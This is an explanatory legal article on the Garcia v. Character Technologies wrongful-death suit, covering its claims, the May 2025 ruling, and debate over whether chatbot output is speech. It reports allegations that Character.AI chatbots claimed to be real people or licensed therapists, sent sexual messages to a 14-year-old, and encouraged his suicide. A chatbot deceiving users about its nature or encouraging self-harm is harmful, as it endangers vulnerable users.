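# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the Character.AI wrongful-death suit and whether chatbot output is speech

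## The death, the app and the lawsuit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after ten months of heavy use of Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google in the federal court in Orlando. It was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to the case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* from Tech Justice Law, one of the two legal groups that represented her.

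The company's main defence was the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. No court decided the facts, so Garcia's claims about her son's last months and what the companies knew remain allegations.

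### The app

Character Technologies launched Character.AI as a website in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and later added a phone app. Users exchange messages with "Characters", which may imitate fictional people or celebrities, or play a role such as a job interviewer. The Characters run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate language. Judge Conway set out Garcia's description of the app in the May 2025 order (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025), which she signed on 20 May and the court filed the next day. According to Garcia, people had downloaded the app more than ten million times by November 2024. It was free, with a premium tier at $9.99 a month that gave faster replies and exclusive content, and it was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

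The company supplied default Characters, and users could make their own by entering a name, a tagline, a short description, a greeting and a "definition", which usually included sample dialogue. Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*, alleged that this gave users much less control than it seemed to, because in a conversation a Character's creator wrote only the greeting and the company's model generated everything after it. Creators also could not read other people's conversations with their Characters, according to the complaint. Garcia further alleged that a Character instructed not to act sexually would do so anyway.

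These details supported Garcia's allegation that the Characters' words were the company's own content. This mattered because a federal statute, Section 230, shields online services from liability for much of what their users post. Judge Conway did not discuss the statute in her order.

Garcia's other main complaint was that the design imitated a human being. Characters stuttered to convey nerves and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh". An ellipsis appeared beside a Character's name, as if someone were typing. Many Characters insisted they were real people when a user asked. The app displayed a small warning that everything the Characters said was made up, but Garcia called it ineffective, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

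Garcia also used the app's finances to argue that the company wanted its young users' conversations as training data, rather than their subscriptions. According to the original complaint, the app cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers, so each would have had to pay roughly $215 a month to cover the costs. That is possible, but the figures are also consistent with a start-up losing money on every customer while it grows, as many do.

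### What Garcia alleged about her son

Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked with various Characters, including one that played a teacher and one that presented itself as a licensed therapist, but mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleged that many of these exchanges were romantic and some sexual, and that Sewell came to believe the Daenerys Character was real. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without it.

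By her account, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. Late in 2023 he started paying for the premium tier. His mood and schoolwork kept getting worse, and his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

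On 23 February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year, and five days later he found it. In their last conversation, by Garcia's account, Sewell told the Daenerys Character that he could come home to her right away, and the Character urged him to do it. He died within about an hour. (The May 2025 order misprints the year as 2025.)

Character Technologies disputed that its chatbot had encouraged suicide. It argued in a filing that the bot had explicitly discouraged Sewell from it, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). Both sides could be right about particular messages, since the messages spanned ten months. The full record never became public. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed further messages from her son's last minutes,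 but that she could not read them because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

Causation would have been harder to prove than the content of the chats. Garcia relied on the timing of Sewell's decline, the therapist's view that some kind of addiction caused it, and the conversations. One would expect that timing if the app harmed him, but also roughly the same timing if he was already becoming unwell and turned to the app for company. A jury would have needed medical evidence to decide between these explanations.

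### Character Technologies and Google

Google was in the case because of its ties to the app's founders before and after they built the app. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been Google engineers. Shazeer played a key role in developing the transformer, the architecture that modern LLMs use, and De Freitas led the team behind LaMDA, a Google LLM that could hold open-ended conversations. According to Garcia, the two sought to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text because they are used to text coming from a person who is accountable for it. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep working on the technology.

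They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 the company made a deal with Google Cloud for the specialised chips that an LLM needs, and Google received a convertible note, a debt that its holder can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's LLM and rehired both founders along with several other key employees.

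Garcia argued that the founders used Character Technologies to test on the public a product that Google considered too risky for its own brand, then brought it back to Google once it had proved itself. She alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", but pleaded this "on information and belief", the phrase plaintiffs use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Google replied that Character Technologies was an entirely separate company and that Google had no role in Sewell's death.

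Shazeer contradicted her under oath in August 2025, three months after the judge's ruling, in a declaration attached to Garcia's Senate testimony. He said the new model drew on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's proprietary code or data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the company's computing power through March 2023, that Google Cloud then won the business in a competitive process, and that he did not consider returning to Google until about November 2023. His lawyers added that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure.

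Garcia's lawyers responded by citing interviews in which Shazeer complained that Google would "move too slow" and described the start-up's attitude as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The remarks show that he was impatient with Google's caution, but not that there was a plan agreed with Google, which is the more serious allegation.

The dates also weaken her allegation that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". By the time of the cloud deal, the app had been public for eight months and Sewell had been using it for some weeks, though most of his use came afterward.

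### The claims

Garcia filed her first complaint on 22 October 2024. Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son’s Suicide* (2024) reported that the court then asked for more information about Google's citizenship. A federal court can generally hear a dispute under state law only if the opposing parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Garcia supplied the details in an amended complaint on 9 November, the version Judge Conway ruled on.

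Garcia sued Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google LLC and Google's parent company, Alphabet Inc. She sued for herself and on behalf of her son's estate. She wanted damages, warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors, and limits on the use of children's data. In her original complaint, she also asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models that the company had built with improperly obtained data.

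The legal scholar Clay Calvert, in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* (2025), called the November version only "slightly amended", and Law360 lists the same causes of action that make up the eleven counts of the original:

- Strict product liability for a design defect: the maker of a product with a dangerous flaw in its plan, such as a missing age check, must pay for the harm even if it was not careless.
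- Strict product liability for failure to warn: the maker must also pay if it sold the product without adequate warning of its dangers.
- Negligence in design: the company failed to take reasonable care when it designed the app.
- Negligence in failing to warn: it failed to take reasonable care to tell children and parents about the risks.
- Negligence per se: breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim counts as carelessness in itself. The law here was a Florida statute on computer pornography and child exploitation.
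- Deceptive and unfair trade practices: the defendants misled consumers, for instance with Characters that claimed to be real people or licensed therapists.
- Unjust enrichment: the defendants kept benefits, in this case Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, that it would be unfair to keep without paying for them.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress: the defendants' conduct was so outrageous that they must answer for the severe distress it caused.
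- Wrongful death: the defendants owe compensation for a death that their wrongful acts caused.
- Survivor action: the estate carries on the claims that Sewell could have brought had he lived.
- Loss of filial consortium: a parent recovers for the loss of a child's company and affection.

Google did not run the app, so Garcia made two further arguments for holding it liable. She argued that Google was a component part manufacturer, a company that supplies part of a finished product and can be liable if that part, or its integration, makes the product defective. She also argued that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies by knowingly giving substantial help to its wrongful acts.

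### What the judge was deciding

The defendants filed motions to dismiss on 24 January 2025, asking the judge to end the case at the start. The judge hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence at this stage. She assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether the law would then allow the plaintiff to win. The complaint must include factual allegations that make the claim plausible, such as "Google supplied the chips and knew the model was dangerous", which the judge must accept for the time being. A legal conclusion such as "Google is liable" is not enough by itself.

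When a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the court has found its legal theory viable and the claim adequately pleaded, but has not decided whether the alleged events happened. Judge Conway said so explicitly when she let the unjust enrichment claim against Google proceed. The claim depended on an allegation that Google had received Sewell's data, and she noted that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, "may reveal such to be untrue".

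A complaint can also meet the standard without being clearly drafted. Google and the founders objected that the complaint lumped the defendants together, so none could tell what it was accused of doing. The judge agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but held that it gave them adequate notice.

The founders also objected that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Both lived in California, and Garcia conceded that they lacked the usual ties to Florida. She argued instead that Character Technologies was their "alter ego". To succeed, she would have to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. The phrase "alter ego" does not appear in her amended complaint, but Judge Conway found allegations in it that "conceivably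 could support" the theory. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence before the founders could renew their objection.

Shazeer tried again in August 2025. He pointed to the company's board, outside investors and separate accounts, and swore that he had been a minority shareholder since its funding round in about March 2023, which would be before Sewell opened the app. Garcia's side described him as majority shareholder, chief executive and sole director. The two sides were still arguing over it in December, a month before the settlement, and Law360's list of headlines on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows no ruling.

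The position after the May 2025 order was this:

| Part of the case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability (design defect and failure to warn) | Survived, so far as the claims concern defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it |
| Negligence (design and failure to warn) and negligence per se | Survived |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived |
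| Wrongful death, survivor action, loss of consortium | Survived, without separate discussion |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no permission to amend |
| Google as component part manufacturer and as aider and abettor | Both theories survived |
| Alphabet Inc. | Dropped at Garcia's request, without prejudice, so she could sue it again |
| The founders' challenge to jurisdiction | Denied for the time being, with leave to refile after 90 days |

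## Why the court would not call the chatbot's output speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every one of Garcia's claims. If Judge Conway had agreed, the case would have ended in May 2025, before the companies had to hand over evidence.

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the Characters wrote, whoever or whatever was speaking. It did not argue that the Characters' words were its own speech. Calvert pointed out that relying on listeners' rights would let the court avoid deciding whether the speaker was the chatbot or its creators. The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, saw another advantage in defamation suits, where a company that never claims to publish its chatbot's words can still deny being their publisher. But he thought the company had given up some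 of its strongest arguments this way. He was also uncomfortable with celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener had allegedly become addicted to it and used it for self-harm.

Garcia answered that the company could not invoke its users' rights, and that the output was not speech. The judge ruled that the company could invoke those rights, but was not ready to rule that the output was speech.

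### The right to listen

A party to a lawsuit can normally assert only its own rights. It may assert someone else's if the two have a close relationship and something hinders the other person from protecting their own interests. Courts apply these conditions loosely to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert its customers' right to equal treatment against an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the Court let a lecturer who had given contraceptives to an unmarried student fight his conviction by asserting the rights of unmarried people.

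In the May 2025 order, Judge Conway treated Character Technologies like the vendor and the lecturer. Garcia wanted to restrict the app's distribution, so the company could argue on behalf of users who would lose access. But those users' right was to receive speech, so the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech.

The judge added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights. She cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat argued that a city licence fee violated free speech. Garcia had relied on the same case. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) reports that the company had called it "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote". Goldman called the judge's footnote a strawman, because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot.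 He was right, but the rest of her reasoning does not depend on the footnote.

### From video games to Justice Barrett

The company described the Characters' output as "pure speech", meaning words rather than conduct that conveys a message. It compared talking with a Character to talking with a computer-controlled character in a video game, or with other people on social media. The Supreme Court had already given First Amendment protection to video games and social media.

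Judge Conway replied that the company had to show how the chatbot resembled these media, not merely assert it. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In two earlier cases, the Supreme Court had identified what made an activity expressive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it reasoned that a private party expresses something when it gathers other people's content into a product of its own.

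Critics objected to that sentence. Goldman replied that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that a court could only ask who the speaker was. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that was not a party to the case, made a related point in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The judge herself had written that speech communicates ideas and has a message, even if an unclear one. The Daenerys Character's declarations of love seem to meet that definition, and the judge did not explain why they might not.

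This is a gap in the reasoning, especially given *Brown*, since the Daenerys Character had a persona, dialogue and something of a plot. The most plausible difference is that human writers usually script a video game character's lines, while nobody wrote the Daenerys Character's replies. Law360 reported that Garcia had made a similar argument, saying the company wanted to extend protection from "expressions of human volition" to an unpredictable system whose outputs humans cannot control. The judge never drew this contrast with video games, but her next steps make the most sense if she had it in mind.

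Garcia also argued that speech requires an intention to convey a particular message, and that an LLM has no intentions. She took this requirement from cases such as *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), which concerned flag burning. The company objected that courts apply that test to conduct, not to words, and Judge Conway agreed. But she reasoned that because the test exists to determine whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, speech itself must be expressive.

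To decide whether the output was expressive, Judge Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which no other justice joined. Barrett wrote that if a platform builds an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She left open whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and an LLM decides what is hateful. Judge Conway found, without further explanation, that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter at this stage of the litigation".

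### A refusal to decide

The judge concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and she refused to end the case on the complaint alone. She did not hold that the output is unprotected, or that it is not speech. That section's heading includes the words "at this stage", and the company could have raised its First Amendment defence again once there was evidence. She also cited another Florida case, in which a judge had declined to dismiss claims so early without binding authority on a disputed question.

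Commentators who disagreed about much else agreed that the court had left the question open. Lyons (2026), who thinks many chatbot outputs are protected, wrote in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the court "punted". A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) noted that the court had not ruled out that AI output may be speech. Judge Conway had therefore not made the ruling FIRE warned about, one "holding that LLM output is not speech". FIRE's more modest complaint does apply to her decision. It argued that leaving the question open also deters speech, because companies cannot know what they might be held liable for.

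Three youth organisations had asked for roughly this result in a brief supporting Garcia. One of them explained in Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that no US court had found LLM output categorically protected, and that a dismissal could be the first such ruling. A law clinic at the University of Colorado drafted the brief. In *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, Neven Grigic, one of the clinic's student attorneys, summarised the brief's argument that courts cannot settle First Amendment questions like this one without a factual record.

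FIRE replied that whether LLM output is speech is a pure question of law, which a court can answer without a factual record. But FIRE also argued that the output is expressive because developers make expressive choices when they train a model. If the answer depends on those choices, it matters which ones Character Technologies made, and in May 2025 the court had no evidence about that.

### Whether listeners need a speaker

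In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert found it odd that Judge Conway had turned to Barrett. Barrett had written about platforms that sort or remove other people's posts, whereas Garcia's case was about newly generated words. More fundamentally, Conway had just accepted that the case depended on users' right to receive speech, so it was unclear to Calvert why it mattered whether the speech came from someone making an editorial choice.

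The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raised the same objection in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), citing older cases. Their best example was *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), about foreign propaganda in the mail. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the Court did not need to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send the propaganda, because Americans had a right to receive it.

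Garcia answered that listeners' rights derive from those of a human speaker. *Lamont* is a problem for her if she meant that the speaker must have First Amendment rights, but less so if she meant only that there must be a speaker, since people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and meant something by it. Neither side had a binding decision about words that no person composed.

A First Amendment right that doesn't depend on a speaker would also be hard to limit. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in an undergraduate law review, argues that users' right to receive chatbot output should trigger First Amendment scrutiny whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker. But it concedes that the doctrine might displace the regulation of "every product that happens to emit words", and that the distinction that would prevent this is fragile.

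Calvert's distinction between removing posts and generating text can also help Garcia. A person at least wrote the post that an LLM removes, but a reply that an LLM generates may have no human author, so Barrett's doubt about human choice applies more strongly to the reply.

Barrett had also suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like. The law professor Jane Bambauer disputed this in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, published on the law blog *Volokh Conspiracy* the day after the court filed the ruling. She observed that Disney might make a superhero film purely to give audiences what they want, and the film would still be speech. She added that the judge herself called the app's content "expressions" when discussing product liability. The Disney example is a good answer to the point about pleasing an audience,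 but it does not answer Barrett's question about LLMs, because people at Disney still choose what the characters say.

### The human choices behind the output

CDT and EFF also argued that even if speech requires a human speaker, many people shape what a chatbot says. Developers choose the training data, and workers label it. Companies write documents on what the model should and should not say. They also hire people to rate its answers against a standard, then use those ratings in training. Developers or users also give the chatbot instructions on how to behave, called a system prompt.

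CDT and EFF compared this with ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules that made it answer "my mother" with a question about other family members. He could not predict everything ELIZA would say, because it often quoted the user, but the two groups saw its rules as his expression. They added that the Supreme Court had recognised cable companies as speakers in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) without requiring them to have perfect control over the resulting message.

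FIRE relied on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a parade express something by choosing who marches in it. It also cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, an April 2025 ruling on claims that the gaming platform Roblox addicted its players. In that case, a federal judge in Illinois held that the First Amendment applied because humans had developed algorithms that produced words and images "its human creators intended". Goldman faulted Judge Conway for not discussing *Angelilli*.

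Whether any human intended the Characters' words was in dispute. CDT and EFF gave one example of clear intention, in which programmers at X reportedly instructed its chatbot to emphasise allegations of a "white genocide" in South Africa, so its posts on the subject carried a message that someone had chosen. But developers can influence a model's general tendencies without choosing what it tells a particular user in a particular conversation. The groups' examples also came from OpenAI, X and other companies, so they show what developers can do rather than what Character Technologies did.

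This argument was awkward for both parties. Claiming the Characters' words as its own expression would make the company easier to blame for them. Garcia had alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every Character, and had described the output as the defendants' own words, which FIRE quoted against her. Her position can be made consistent, since a manufacturer can be responsible for what a machine does without meaning anything by it, but it would have been easier to defend if she had not called the output the company's words.

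CDT and EFF also argued that users express themselves through chatbots, so a poem about trees or a polite email to a neighbour is mainly the expression of the person who asked for it. They extended this to implicit requests, such as when a user confides in a chatbot that its makers have set up to be comforting. The argument is persuasive for the email. Applied to Sewell, it would make the Character's replies partly his own expression, even though Garcia alleged that he believed the Character was real.

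Scholars had divided along similar lines before the case. Salib (2024) argues in the *Washington University Law Review* against treating AI outputs as protected speech, warning that protection could have dire consequences for lawmaking. He also describes the views he opposes. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the outputs to programmers; Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in many common cases, to the system's creators; and Cass Sunstein mainly to users. Lawrence Lessig also opposes protection for machine-generated speech, but he thinks an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine would probably grant it, so he wants courts to rethink the doctrine. His concession suggests that existing law favours the company more than the *Garcia* court allowed.

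The youth organisations drew a parallel with copyright, which US law denies to works without a human author. This is one of their weaker arguments, because the First Amendment protects people who publish facts even though nobody can copyright a fact.

### AI as a tool

FIRE's broadest argument was that AI is a tool for producing and transmitting words, and that constitutional protection does not vary with the tool. It asked whether, if AI output were not speech, the government could stop chatbots from criticising officials or make them erase references to the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. According to Bambauer, Volokh asked whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing content critical of the state's governor. CDT and EFF imagined a ban on writing wedding vows for same-sex or interracial couples.

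These laws would be alarming, but a court could strike many of them down without deciding Garcia's case. A person who asks ChatGPT for help writing an attack on the governor, and then publishes it, is plainly speaking, and so is the couple who read out the vows. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a 2024 ruling that FIRE cited, a federal court blocked a California law against distributing deceptive AI-generated videos of candidates, but there too people were distributing the videos. The examples are harder when the chatbot simply answers a question, such as a student's question about the history of the military. FIRE's worry has real force there because the user is only a listener, as Sewell was for much of his conversations.

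FIRE also thought Judge Conway's approach clashed with defamation law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements ChatGPT had made about him. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, the day before Judge Conway signed her order. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so FIRE reasoned that if LLM output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone. The law firm Davis+Gilbert also contrasted the two rulings in *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, and read the Georgia one as suggesting that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

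The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Walters sued over what a chatbot said about him, while Garcia sued over what a chatbot said to her son. A court can decide whether a text makes a false statement about someone without first deciding whether the Constitution protects the machine's output. A defamation claim can also fail because some other element is missing. Still, *Walters* shows that a court can apply ordinary defamation law to an LLM's output, which makes it harder to argue that the output is merely computation.

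### If the output were speech

A ruling that the output was speech would have helped the company a great deal, because courts have mostly rejected attempts to hold the media responsible for what audiences do. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to impose a duty of care on broadcasters after a boy who had allegedly become addicted to television violence committed violence himself. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), brought after a man who had been listening to Tupac Shakur killed a Texas state trooper, the court feared that liability would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music". Judge Conway cited both cases in her First Amendment analysis, but only to show that audiences have rights.

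*When Chatbots Talk*, from the newsletter midwesterncitizen, reports that Character Technologies' lawyers pointed in particular to failed suits over suicides, including ones that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Publishers have also escaped liability for false information. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two mushroom enthusiasts who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. They sued the publisher and lost.

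Garcia could have distinguished these cases. A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, but the Characters answered Sewell individually for ten months. She also based much of her case on the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than on what the Characters said.

First Amendment protection would not have guaranteed the company a win either. The First Amendment does not cover certain kinds of speech, such as incitement and obscenity, and Garcia argued that it also does not protect speech that furthers harmful conduct. CDT and EFF wanted the output to count as speech, but said this would not settle how strictly courts should review restrictions on chatbots or rule out liability arising from chatbots.

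As a fallback, Garcia argued that the court should apply intermediate scrutiny. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that under this test, a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, must not burden much more speech than necessary, and must leave people other ways to communicate. A requirement to check users' ages would be more likely to pass than a rule about what Characters may say.

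Bambauer, one of the ruling's sharper critics, did not think speech status would decide a case like this one either. In an earlier article, which Jotwell reviewed, she had "little doubt" that the First Amendment would cover AI output, but denied that such coverage creates "anything like an absolute immunity", especially against negligence claims for physical harm. She thought those claims would depend mainly on whether the company owed the injured person a duty of care.

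## How a chatbot app became a product, and who answers for it

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. If the judge had agreed, Garcia would have lost both of her strict liability claims even if the First Amendment defence had failed. That ruling would not have ended her negligence claims.

Software is a hard case because this area of law grew up around physical goods. Florida takes its rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The relevant section doesn't define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. A later edition defines a product as tangible property, but adds that other items, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Character Technologies distributed its app to the public, as a carmaker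 does, but it also kept running the app and answered each user individually, as a service provider does. Garcia argued that the app could have some aspects of a service and still be a product.

### Words, containers and apps

Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and Judge Conway cited three examples in the May 2025 order. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a court declined to extend strict liability to the "words or pictures" in Dungeons & Dragons materials. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the plaintiffs blamed video games, films and internet content for a series of killings. The court distinguished ideas from the objects that carry them, so product liability would cover a video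 cassette that catches fire but not the film recorded on it.

Courts disagree about whether online platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not consider its recommendation algorithms. The same year, a federal judge in California handling the mass litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media compared some of the platforms' functions to tangible property and held that defects in them could support a product liability claim.

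Judge Conway relied on two Florida cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff objected to the dating app's lack of age detection and to an interface that showed the nearest users first. A magistrate judge recommended letting the product claims proceed because they concerned Grindr's design choices, not its users' messages.

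These authorities are weak. *Brookes* is a state trial court's ruling, and no judge ever adopted the *Grindr* recommendation, as Judge Conway acknowledged in a footnote. Grindr objected to it, and the parties then ended the case. The *Brookes* court also reasoned that the "tangible medium" that delivers information is clearly a product, but that term fits a cassette better than an app.

Goldman thought Judge Conway should have held that intangible things are never products, because product liability is about physical goods. That seems too strong, given that electricity can count as a product under the Restatement. But he was right that she was extending the law with very little precedent.

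### Which side of the line

Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Four of Garcia's allegations show how this test works and where it is hard to apply.

The **missing age check** is the clearest case of a design defect, because a check would change who can use the app without changing anything a Character says. Goldman objected that the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Goldman's objection is therefore no longer true of age checks in general, though it may still hold for an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia would also have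 had trouble proving causation. The app was rated 12 and up and Sewell was 14, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let him in. She would have had to show that a reasonable company would have excluded children his age or given them a safer version.

The lack of a reporting tool is also a matter of design, since such a tool would let users report a Character regardless of what it had said. But it is unclear who would have used one. By Garcia's account, Sewell felt he had fallen in love with the Daenerys Character, and his parents did not know what the app was really like.

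Judge Conway counted the Characters' human mannerisms as design and described the Characters as "programmed" to use them. That description fits the ellipsis that appears while a Character "types", which the company could remove without changing the words of the conversation. It fits "Uhm" or a written stutter less well, because those are part of the text, and a novelist who gave a character the same habits would be making an expressive choice. The company's programming and training also influence everything else a Character writes, so if being "programmed" were enough to make something design, the messages about suicide would be design too.

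The judge treated the sexual and suicidal messages as content. But Garcia also complained that users could not exclude indecent content, and the judge counted that as design. Garcia alleged in her original complaint that a much safer product would have cost little or nothing extra to make. But a court can't tell whether the missing filter was a defect without looking at the messages it would have blocked, so conversations that the test excludes as expression can still be used as evidence of a design defect.

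Judge Conway connected the two sides by reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning would also apply to the game in *Wilson*, whose violence was possible only because of how Midway designed it, but the court there refused to call the game a product.

Goldman called the line between defects in the app and expression within it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Garcia's brief partly supports him. Law360 reported that she argued the issue was the defendants' design of a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would send her son sexual material and encourage his suicide, not simply that it did so. On that theory, the defect is the chatbot's tendency to produce a certain kind of content.

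This difficulty did not arise in the two Florida app cases. Lyft's app could distract a driver regardless of the message on the screen, and on Grindr the messages came from other users. But Sewell's alleged injury came largely through the meaning of words that Character Technologies' own model generated.

Still, Goldman goes too far in saying that the distinction collapses altogether, because a court could ask whether an engineer could identify and fix the defect without knowing what the Characters say. The missing age check and reporting tool would pass this test, the missing filter would fail, and the mannerisms would have to be considered one by one. The test would have left Garcia with a narrower case, in which she had to prove that those features would have made a difference to her son.

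### Duty of care

Negligence requires a duty of care, and Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent someone else's suicide. A defendant can assume that duty by taking custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient it can supervise and restrain. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that their control over an app aimed at minors was enough, but Judge Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

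The judge found a duty on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a case about an accident with an underground power cable, the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others has a duty. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the app's dangers, and they controlled its release, so the judge held that they had a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions.

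The general rule in *McCain* can coexist with the special rule about suicide, because *McCain* applies to people who create the danger, while the suicide rule protects people who merely fail to prevent a death. At trial, Garcia would have faced the causation question of whether the app created the danger.

The content test applies only to the product liability claims, so Garcia could have relied on the messages themselves to prove negligence, unless the First Amendment prevented it.

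### The remaining claims

The negligence per se claim relied most directly on the messages. The Florida statute makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live over an online service when the person knows or should know that a child under 16 is watching. Some of the Characters' messages to Sewell described kissing and moaning. Judge Conway said both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" about whether this counted as simulated sexual activity, and let the claim proceed. Goldman listed questions she had not addressed, including whether a text conversation can be simulated sex and whether the defendants had the state of mind the statute requires. This was probably the weakest claim to survive, because the statute's scope is largely a legal question that the judge could have asked the parties to brief properly.

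The defendants argued that to claim failure to warn, Garcia had to allege a history of monitoring her son's technology or reading software warnings. The judge knew of no such requirement and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. Goldman wondered how a warning would have reached her, since her son was the one using the app. That is a fair question about a notice inside a chat, but less so about the age rating, which a parent can see in an app store. The app did display a notice that everything the Characters said was made up, but the notice did not mention the danger of becoming dependent on them.

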